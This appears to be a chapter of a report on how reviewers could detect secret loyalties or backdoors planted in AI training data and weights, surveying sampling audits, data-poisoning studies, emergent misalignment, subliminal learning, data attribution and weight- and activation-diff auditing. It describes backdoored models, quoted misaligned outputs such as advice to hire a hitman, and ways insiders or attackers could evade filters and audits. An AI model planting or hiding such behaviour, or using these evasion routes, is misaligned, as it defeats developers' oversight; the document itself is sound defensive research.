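The grader deserves the closest look, because a single rule in it can affect every answer. If Larkfield's engineer adds a line of code that gives an extra point for praising the chief executive, a diff will show it as clearly as it showed the line in the prompt. But many graders are not ordinary code. DeepSeek used reward models, which are neural networks that score answers. A preference for the chief executive could be stored in a reward model's weights, where nobody can read it.

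Some recent training steps leave even less to review. At the end of *DeepSeek-V4*'s training, the new model wrote text and learned to match several specialist models' predictions on that text. A reviewer would have to trust the specialists' weights. The Abu Dhabi team trained five specialists and then merged their weights into one model, which took a few minutes and used no examples.

### How many examples to read

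When a dataset is too long to read, a reviewer can carry out a sampling audit, which means checking a random part of it in order to judge the whole. Suppose that a fraction f of the examples is bad and that the reviewer recognises every bad example she sees. One random example is harmless with probability 1 − f, so the chance that n random examples are all harmless is

(1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad example, this has to fall to 0.05. Solving for n gives

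n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

The short form works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small f, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f.

In one of Lamerton and Roger's experiments, 3.125% of the training data was meant to implant the loyalty. The exact formula gives a sample of 95 examples, which a person could read in an hour and a half. A random sample of 95 works about as well on a million examples as on ten thousand, provided that someone other than the engineer draws it and no training data is missing from the record.

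Pretraining data can be far harder to sample. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in a model by hiding 250 bad documents in 260 billion tokens of text. Banerjee and Aarne take such a document to be 1,150 tokens long. If the rest of the corpus has documents of the same length, it holds about 226 million of them, and roughly one in 900,000 is bad. The reviewer now needs a sample of 2.7 million documents. At one minute each and 2,000 working hours a year, that is more than 22 years of work for one person. (Souly and colleagues themselves give an average of 1,680 tokens, which would reduce it to about 15 years.)

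If the number of bad documents is fixed, the sample needed to find one grows in proportion to the corpus. Finding one of 250 bad documents means reading about 1.2% of the corpus, whatever its size. For the larger *DeepSeek-V4* model, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens, that is about 340 million documents, or nearly 2,900 years of reading.

All of this assumes a reviewer who never overlooks a bad example. If she recognises only a share r of them, the formula still works with r × f in place of f, so the sample has to be about 1/r times as large:

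| Share of bad examples recognised | Sample when 3.125% are bad | Sample when 250 in 226 million are bad |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95 | 2.7 million |
| Half | 191 | 5.4 million |
| One in ten | 958 | 27 million |
| One in a hundred | about 9,600 | more than the whole corpus |

In the bottom right case, a reviewer who read all 226 million documents would still have an 8% chance of recognising none of the 250 bad examples. If the bad examples look completely harmless, r is zero and the reviewer won't recognise any of them, however large the sample.

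### Where the figure of 250 comes from

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would make large models harder to attack, since even 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot of text. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

The researchers pretrained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, got either half or double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 bad documents into each corpus. Each bad document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish whenever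 the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to switch into German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 bad examples brought the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A small sampling audit could miss that many. If a reviewer reads 1,000 random examples from a set of 150,000 and finds nothing, she can be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of the set is bad. But 0.3% is about 450 examples, several times as many as this backdoor needed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 90 bad examples,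 she would have to read about 4,900. That would take two weeks, which is quite feasible.

The experiments have limits that matter for secret loyalties. They tested very simple behaviours, writing gibberish and switching language, partly because the researchers could measure these during pretraining without first turning the model into an assistant. Further training may also remove such a backdoor. When the team fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 on 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in a smaller open model. But this training targeted the exact behaviour that the attacker had planted, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to target.

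Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour in the pretraining data, then put their models through a full course of clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The backdoor makes an agent download and run an attacker's script when it meets a trigger, such as a file path containing the word "anthropic". When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the malicious command for 92.7% of the test prompts at least once in 32 attempts per prompt.

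Much smaller doses had very little effect. With 250 documents, the attack never worked in any of the five combinations of model and trigger tested. With 2,500, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, using a different trigger, a string of rare characters. With 50,000, the rate was 0.8% on that model but 20.8% on a smaller one with a smaller corpus. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences may be noise. Even so, 250 documents are clearly not enough for every attack, and the number needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

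Lamerton and Roger found the same in fine-tuning. They trained one model to praise a politician whenever it saw a fixed phrase, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. The more complicated secret loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. Sampling is therefore weakest against crude backdoors and more promising against loyalties, which seem to need more data. An attacker with better-written examples might need fewer, and nobody has yet measured the minimum for a loyalty.

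### AI readers and false alarms

A company can also have an AI model read the data. A common rule of thumb is that a model uses about a third as much computation to read a token as to train on it. A model with a tenth as many weights as the new one could therefore read the whole corpus with about 3% of the computation needed to train the new model. The company would then not need to sample, and the quality of the review would depend on how often the smaller model misses bad examples and how often it flags good ones.

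Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random transcripts from each version of their training data for concern, on a scale from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was bad, 5 of the 7 transcripts with the top rating came from the bad part. At 6.25%, 3 of 5 did, and at 3.125%, 1 of 3 did. They point out that a single correct flag is enough to start an investigation.

The share fell because there were fewer bad transcripts to find, not because the monitor got worse. In each case, the monitor gave the top rating to two harmless transcripts, about 2% of the harmless ones it saw. A random hundred would contain about 12, 6 and 3 bad transcripts in the three cases, so the monitor probably caught between a third and a half of them. These numbers are very small, and 1 in 3 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 6% to 79%.

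Suppose such a monitor flags 40% of bad examples and 2% of good ones. In a fine-tuning set of 150,000 examples with 90 bad ones, it would flag 36 bad examples and about 3,000 good ones. Only about 1% of the flagged examples would be bad, but one person could read them all in a little over a week and would have 36 chances to notice the problem.

In the pretraining corpus of 226 million documents, the same monitor would flag 100 of the 250 bad ones along with 4.5 million good ones. Reading every flagged document would take one person 38 years, longer than reading the random sample. The reviewer would do better to sample from the flagged documents. The monitor is 20 times as likely to flag a bad document as a good one, so bad documents are about 20 times as common among those it flags as in the whole corpus, and the necessary sample falls from 2.7 million to about 130,000. Reading that many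 would take one person 13 months, or a team of twelve about a month. The sample would probably include a bad document, which the company could use to search for similar ones.

Error rates would probably be higher against a careful attacker. The bad transcripts in the experiment showed a model encouraging political violence, which is hard to miss. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with less obvious material, in which about 2% of the examples were bad and all of those looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject. Most of the automatic filters found none of them. An AI judge that scored each example for quality, safety and confidentiality did no better than chance, since only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were bad.

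The filters that developers already run on web text do little to catch poisoned data, because they are designed to remove badly written pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested such filters on poisoned text from three published attacks and on its clean counterpart, and the share kept never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. One widely used quality filter passed 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a project that supplies misleading material to AI companies' web crawlers, but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

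### A filter for 100 trillion tokens

Banerjee and Aarne argue that even a very accurate filter would let through enough bad data to matter. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that removes 99.9% of bad text. The attacker needs to get 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each past the filter, or about 287,000 tokens in total. Since only one in a thousand gets through, the attacker has to insert 287 million tokens, which is 0.00029% of the corpus. If the filter removed 99%, 29 million would be enough.

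The arithmetic assumes that 250 documents would still be enough in a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, which is nearly 400 times as large as the biggest one Souly and colleagues tested. Their corpora differed in size by a factor of about 40 and the required number hardly changed, which supports some extrapolation, though perhaps not this much. If the number instead grew in proportion to the corpus from 260 billion tokens upwards, about 96,000 documents would have to survive, so the attacker would have to insert 96 million, or 0.11% of the corpus. The number that must survive could lie anywhere between 250 and 96,000, and the results of Hu and colleagues suggest that it would be higher for behaviour more useful than gibberish.

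The filter is also more effective than the tiny percentage makes it seem, because it multiplies the attacker's work by a thousand. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of the comments someone plants on web pages would end up in a training corpus. At that rate, an outsider would have to post about 190,000 comments to get 250 into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. The imagined filter would raise this to about 190 million, a serious obstacle for an outsider.

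An insider can avoid most of this work by adding the 250 documents after the filter has run or by writing them to pass it. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne want companies to restrict who can see and change their filters. They also suggest planting known bad samples from time to time to check that nobody has secretly weakened the filter.

Their calculation assumes, in the filter's favour, that it never removes good text. They acknowledge that a real filter would remove some, and that this would make the model less capable. A filter with the 2% false-alarm rate from the earlier example would delete 2 trillion of the 100 trillion tokens.

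### What people can read in full

The table shows how long one person would need to read several kinds of training material at one minute per task, answer or example. Where only the token count is known, the pace is 1,150 tokens a minute. That is around 860 words a minute, much faster than most people read, which is under 300.

| Material | Amount | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning tasks of Hu and colleagues | 200 | 3 hours |
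| Answers that their model wrote to those tasks | 32,000 | 3 months |
| Fine-tuning set of Lamerton and Roger | 60,000 conversations | 6 months |
| Fine-tuning set of Hu and colleagues | 150,000 examples | 15 months |
| Fine-tuning of the largest *K2-Horizon* model | 330 billion tokens | 2,400 years |
| Pretraining of the larger *DeepSeek-V4* model | 33 trillion tokens | 240,000 years |

A team of ten could read any of the first four sets in a couple of months, and much faster if it read only the examples added since the last approved version. For sets of this size, a company can have people read every new example before training, much as it does with prompts. It can do the same for the tasks and grading code used in reinforcement learning, at least where the grader is a program and not another model.

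No person can read all of the data used for pretraining, or for fine-tuning on the scale of *K2-Horizon*. An AI model can read all of it, but people will see only a random sample and whatever the AI flags.

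## Why reading an example may not show what it teaches

Even if Larkfield's reviewer could read every example in a training set, she might not know what the model would learn from them. A line in a prompt is an instruction, so its words give her a fair idea of its effect. Training makes the text of an example slightly more probable, but that text usually contains no instruction about how the model should behave in general.

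### How examples add up

At each step of training, software measures the model's error on a batch of examples and calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. The resulting list, with one number per weight, is the gradient. The software then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

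Training on one example moves the weights by a very small step. The finished model is the sum of thousands or millions of these steps, and each step depends on where the earlier ones left the weights. The model also uses the same weights for many different tasks, so a step that makes one answer more likely can change the answers to unrelated questions.

The examples also don't determine which general rule the model learns. If customers who need a loan get a recommendation for the same bank in a hundred of Larkfield's support conversations, the model might learn to recommend that bank for loans, or to promote it whenever money comes up. Both rules fit all hundred examples. In the experiment with old bird names, Clarke and colleagues changed which rule their models learned by adding 20,000 harmless examples.

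### From insecure code to violent advice

Models can generalise much further than from loans to money. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, January 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 programming requests. Every answer was code with a security flaw, given without explanation. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

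As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. When another asked for its philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of eight questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people in ways its developers never intended. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When the researchers trained the newer GPT-4.1 the same way, the rate was about 50%. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

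The researchers compared the model trained on insecure code with three others. One was trained on secure code, and another on examples of complying with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure answers, but in its examples the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. None of the three showed similar misalignment.

The third comparison matters most for a reviewer, because the same answers had very different effects depending on the request before them. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers. Code that secretly endangers an unsuspecting user fits a malicious assistant, so training on it may strengthen that whole character along with the habit of writing such code. They cite some support from another team, which identified a "toxic persona" feature in a model's internal activity. The feature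 became stronger with training on insecure code and then appeared in answers to unrelated questions.

A security engineer reading these 6,000 examples would have noticed the flaws, but she would have predicted a model that writes bad code, not one that recommends murder. The result surprised even researchers. It does not depend on code or on OpenAI's models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

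This has obvious weaknesses as a method of attack. A model that praises Nazis will be caught in its first test, although the researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when a trigger word was present. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of a mixed dataset to cause the effect. At that proportion, a reviewer who could recognise the flaws would have a 98% chance of finding one in a random sample of three examples. Later training on a smaller number of harmless examples also reduced the misalignment considerably.

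### Traits in lists of numbers

In a second experiment, the training examples contained nothing that a reviewer could recognise as the trait they taught. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt saying that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the system prompt. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a model without the owl prompt had no such effect.

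The researchers first described this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. In another version, the teacher was a GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its number lists. Almost 10% of the student's answers to ordinary questions were still misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Written solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect. The researchers kept only correct solutions in which an AI judge found no sign of misalignment, but about 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder.

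Cloud and colleagues tried three ways of finding the traits in the data. They read the most common outputs, asked an AI model to judge the examples, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the preference. None of these worked reliably, so reading the whole dataset would probably not have helped a reviewer find the traits.

The effect was reliable only when the teacher and student started from the same or closely matched weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point, but most other pairs of different models did not. The signal therefore seems to be a pattern that affects only a particular set of weights, rather than a coded reference to owls in the lists, which any capable model should have been able to learn from.

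A theorem in the same article explains why the starting point matters. The argument is short if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ<sub>T</sub> be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight for some input. The trait shifts the teacher's output on that input by about JΔ<sub>T</sub>. A student with the original weights that takes one small step towards the teacher's output changes its own weights by

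Δ<sub>S</sub> = c · JᵀJΔ<sub>T</sub>

where c is a positive number. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ<sub>T</sub> · Δ<sub>S</sub> = c · |JΔ<sub>T</sub>|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait and almost always moves towards it. This is true whether the input is about owls, numbers or anything else. If the two models start from different weights, each has its own J, and this guarantee no longer holds.

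The theorem covers a single, very small training step. It does not give the size of the effect after a full training run, and researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it depends on a particular kind of fine-tuning. LoRA uses less computing power than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. In the paper's experiments with small open-weight models, traits passed most strongly through add-ons of intermediate size and weakly or not at all through very small and very large ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

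The system prompt mattered too. One student, trained with the Qwen models' standard system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt, but in only 13% when tested with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues also describe earlier work that traced the effect to the places in the data where the teacher chose a different token from the one the student would have. Leaving those tokens out of training eliminated the effect.

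These results should reassure a developer that trains all of a model's weights. They are less reassuring about GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The trait's dependence on the prompt limits where it appears, but also means that an auditor who tests the model under a different prompt could miss it.

Subliminal learning may not be limited to odd preferences. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes a teacher with extra training in programming. A student with the same ancestor learned from 5,664 of the teacher's one-word answers to unrelated prompts and scored 5.3 percentage points higher on a programming test than a carefully matched control. The benefit varied between tasks and models.

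### When filters know what to look for

Better filters may not solve the problem. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned data survived all eleven data-level defences they tested, including filters given an exact description of what to look for.

Filters are still useful. The same filters stopped older kinds of poisoning, which leave more obvious traces in the text, and a company that dropped them would make an insider's work much easier. Draganov and colleagues also audited the finished models and could sometimes expose an altered one by asking it direct questions, though audits did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger. In the earlier auditing experiments, too, a broad tendency was much easier to find than a narrow one. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on the dataset with audits of the model and records of where the data came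 from.

### Tracing behaviour back to examples

If the text of an example does not show its effect, a reviewer could try to measure the effect. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see how the output changes, but this takes a separate training run for every example.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They compare the gradient of an example with the gradient of the output under investigation:

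influence = g(output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Here g is a gradient, and H describes the curvature of the error as the weights change. A high score means the model would probably have been less likely to produce the output if it had not been trained on this example. H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high-scoring examples are really the relevant ones. The researchers trained small models with and without all the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the model trained on those sentences got right, they checked how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed group. The table gives the best result among three methods.

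| What the model had learned | Relevant sentences among the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words like "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on mixed public text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

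Ordinary keyword search found the relevant sentences for "himself" every time, so a more sophisticated tool is not always better. Its low figures are not all errors, though, because many of the other sentences it ranked highly were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Someone searching the data for the source of a behaviour may therefore need to look at sentences that do not show that behaviour.

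Attribution takes less computation than it used to, but it still takes a lot for large datasets. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran attribution on a model with 110 billion weights using only four high-end processors. Their test covered 512 passages of 512 tokens each, while the larger *DeepSeek-V4* model learned from about 126 million times as much text. Because the software computes a gradient for every example it scores, scoring a whole corpus takes roughly as much computation as training on it again. Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of about 5 million sentences. Checking the results can also take a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to confirm its attributions through retraining.

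Computation is much less of an obstacle for a fine-tuning set of 60,000 conversations. Liu and colleagues tested their scores on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights, by removing passages one at a time and retraining. Their best scores had a correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects, but the experiment used only 512 short passages.

Investigators can trace an output to training examples only once they know which output is suspicious, so attribution is more useful after an incident than during a review. Some example will also rank highest for any output, even an innocent one. A score for one example can also miss the effect of a group. If 10,000 lists of numbers together teach a model to express a love of owls, removing one list will change almost nothing.

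Investigators can get around this last problem by removing many examples at once. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining models' internal activity, traced a harmful behaviour in the open model OLMo 2 to its preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. The researchers removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, or swapped their labels, and retrained the model. Reading them all would take one person about three months, but an investigator might see what they had in common after the first few dozen.

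### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Reviewers would benefit more from knowing a dataset's effects before anyone trains on it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, developed a method for predicting these effects from preference data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Many of these correspond to something a person can recognise, such as refusing a request or discussing religion.

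In one version of the method, the software first records which features are active in each answer. It groups related features into concepts, and groups pairs of answers that concern similar topics. For every pair, it calculates u, which is positive if a concept appears more in the preferred answer and negative if it appears more in the rejected one. It then compares each topic with the rest of the data:

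predicted effect = average u within the topic − average u elsewhere

The subtraction removes differences that run through the whole dataset. Preferred answers may simply be longer, for instance, and so contain more of everything.

The researchers tried this on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs that the research institute Ai2 used to train its Olmo models. They made their predictions, trained a model with 8 billion weights on the data, and compared its answers before and after training. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed. A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of request, accounted for 58%.

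Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the work, reports some findings that a human reader of the data would probably have missed. Many preference pairs rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests presented as fiction, and after training it refused fewer harmful requests. Another group taught it to flatter users who shared pseudo-profound ideas about physics. Few people would think to test a model for what a third group rewarded, which was writing stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers described the scene in detail, while the rejected ones politely declined.

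Such a group often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. Finding groups this small is promising for catching a loyalty, though perhaps not the simplest backdoors. But most of the evidence comes from data assembled in good faith. The researchers planted some behaviours, including a habit of talking about goblins, by changing the data for 5% of the prompts. Goodfire reports that the method found the goblin habit, but a reader would have found it too, so this is weak evidence that the method can find examples that look innocent. Goodfire also sells the software, and it lists other kinds of training data as future work.

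Finding a problem is easier than removing it. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of the behaviours that were specific to certain requests. They reduced these behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for inventing web links on sensitive subjects. Removing the matching pairs did not fully solve the problem of the strange fan fiction, possibly because an earlier training stage contained many more such stories.

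Other groups have made similar predictions with some success. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used preference data to predict which values a model would express more or less strongly after training. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.741, where 1 would be perfect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

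Both Olmo studies used an unusually open model. Ai2 points out that Goodfire's researchers needed the preference data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes, all of which are public for Olmo. A reviewer inside a company could have the same access and use it to make a useful forecast of a preference dataset's main effects, but she could not yet rule out other effects.

### Who or what produced the data

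The teacher's system prompt, "You love owls", was the only evidence in the owl experiment that anyone could have understood. The prompt never entered the dataset, so a reviewer who read only the number lists would have missed it. If she had also seen how the lists were made, she would have noticed the problem as quickly as she would notice the line about Larkfield's chief executive.

A reviewer therefore needs to know who or what produced the data as well as what it contains. Suppose the Larkfield engineer generated his 2,000 new support conversations with an AI model. His colleague should see which model he used, the prompt he gave it and any code that selected or edited the results. The prompt and code are ordinary text, so she can review them with a diff. She should also see each conversation in full, because the same insecure code had different effects depending on what the user had asked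 for.

This works less well when the trait is in the teacher's weights. The misaligned GPT-4.1 that wrote number lists had a harmless prompt, and the warning sign was the insecure code in its own training data. The reviewer would have to find out how the teacher was trained, and perhaps how the teacher's teacher was. For a model trained largely on synthetic text, as the *K2-Horizon* models were, much of the review would concern other models. A base model shared by teacher and student would be a reason for extra care, but a different base model would not prove that the data was safe.

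Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data come from, as well as how models behave. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to combine data filters with auditable records of the data they used and its sources. However, such a record is only as reliable as the person or system that writes it. The engineer could generate his conversations with one prompt and enter a different one in the record, and a reviewer might not be able to tell from reading the conversations.

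## What comparing two sets of weights can show

A reviewer who cannot trust the record of how the training data was made can still examine how training changed the weights. Larkfield has checkpoints from before and after the engineer's fine-tuning run. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives the closest equivalent to a prompt diff.

### A diff of three weights

Suppose a tiny model has three weights that set how warmly it writes about a topic. It represents each topic as three numbers, multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds up the results to get a warmth score. Invoices are (1, 1, 0), tax forms are (0, 1, 1) and the chief executive is (1, 0, 1). The table shows the weights and warmth scores before and after fine-tuning.

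| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Invoices | Tax forms | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| New model | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Difference | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |

The diff is +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, one change for each of the model's three weights. It is complete, and it is exact because adding it to the old weights gives the new ones. But it doesn't show that the change concerns the chief executive. Her warmth score rose because of weights 1 and 3, which also affect invoices and tax forms. Weight 2 doesn't affect her score. It fell only because the other two changes would otherwise have raised the warmth scores for invoices and tax forms too.

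A reviewer who knew how the model represents each topic could work out what a difference between two sets of weights means. Nobody has a list of these representations for a large model, which has billions of weights in many layers, each working on the output of the one before. Large models also represent more concepts than they have separate numbers for, so the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition.

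The size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its importance. If the three weights had changed by +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, each would have moved as far as before, but the model would have become warmer about invoices and stayed the same on the other two topics. In a real network, someone could reorder the internal units of a layer, along with the weights attached to them, and change millions of numbers without changing any of the model's answers.

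A very simple change to the weights can also produce a hidden behaviour. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, used rank-1 changes, the simplest kind that LoRA fine-tuning allows. A rank-1 change adds the product of one column of numbers and one row to each table of weights. In a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, 8,192 numbers would determine all 16.8 million changes. Rank-1 changes were enough to make a model bring basketball into its answers whenever a message began with a certain code, and answer normally otherwise.

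Subtraction also removes everything the two checkpoints share, so the diff won't show a backdoor that was already in the old one. Someone had already read the old lines of Larkfield's prompt, but nobody has read the old weights.

### Comparing what two models compute

Researchers can also give two models the same text and compare their activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way from its input to its output. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this in four steps:

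1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each position.
3. They inserted the average difference into a model's activations while it worked on a prompt designed to make it name a matching word.
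4. They added an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, which exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had taught it.

One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as Cloud and colleagues' models had for owls. Step 3 produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In step 4, the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the model began writing about "a cozy cat coffee". The activations contained readable signs of cats even though the training data had none.

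The researchers gave these results to an AI agent that could also ask both models five questions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but not the results. Details were harder to recover: the agent with the results gave a largely complete description for 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so for 1%.

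These models were unusually easy to examine because all their fine-tuning examples shared a theme. A model can reduce its errors on such data by keeping that theme active all the time, even when it reads unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Fine-tuning a model into a general chat assistant left few or no traces. Larkfield's engineer mixed his 2,000 conversations with 100,000 others, so they are much more diluted than the themed examples in any of these mixtures.

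A newer method works better when the fine-tuning data is mixed with ordinary text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that two models give to every possible next token. At each position in a collection of ordinary text, the software lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts which tokens were listed most often. A word's score can rise noticeably even if the word is still far too unlikely for the model to write. The method found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. In models with planted biases, it found words related to just over a third of the biases, so an auditor using it would still have missed most of them.

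Both methods involve searching for traces in text unrelated to the hidden behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for the kinds of prompt on which a suspect model behaves unusually. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

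One backdoor in the study made a model quote Voldemort to users who wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The group of test prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518, although its prompts didn't set off the backdoor. An auditor could therefore get close to a trigger without guessing it. For all eight backdoored models, the ranking placed relevant groups higher than chance would. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and they don't expect the method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because it has no related subjects to test.

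They also tried training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The backdoor then worked at most 48% of the time instead of always, and they concluded that evading the method is difficult without weakening the backdoor. An attacker might accept a weaker backdoor that is harder to find. In the version that worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it.

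### A shared dictionary of features

The sparse autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues used on preference data breaks one model's activity into features. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It learns a single list of features from both, and for each feature it learns the pattern that the feature adds to each model's activations. Comparing the lengths of these patterns shows which model uses the feature:

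R = |old pattern| / (|old pattern| + |new pattern|)

A feature that both models use equally has an R of 0.5, and one found only in the new model has an R near 0. A reviewer would examine the features near 0 first. Each comes with examples of the text that activates it most, so this method comes closer than the others to giving a readable list of changes.

The list can contain false entries. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examined 3,176 features that a standard crosscoder had assigned only to the chat version of a model. It found that most were not specific to that version and that the crosscoder's training method had caused the error. A better training method removed most of these errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that some may remain, because fine-tuning can change how a model represents an old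 feature and make it look new. It recommends treating features that seem to exist in only one model as hypotheses to test.

Missing entries matter more for catching an insider. A crosscoder learns by reconstructing both models' activations with a limited number of features at a time. Common features that both models share reduce its error most, so it tends to leave out a rare feature that fine-tuning added. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserved 80% of the features for differences and added a penalty for failing to reproduce them. In ten fine-tuned models, this version found features that changed the new behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. In a cat-loving model, one feature responded to cats together with numbers.

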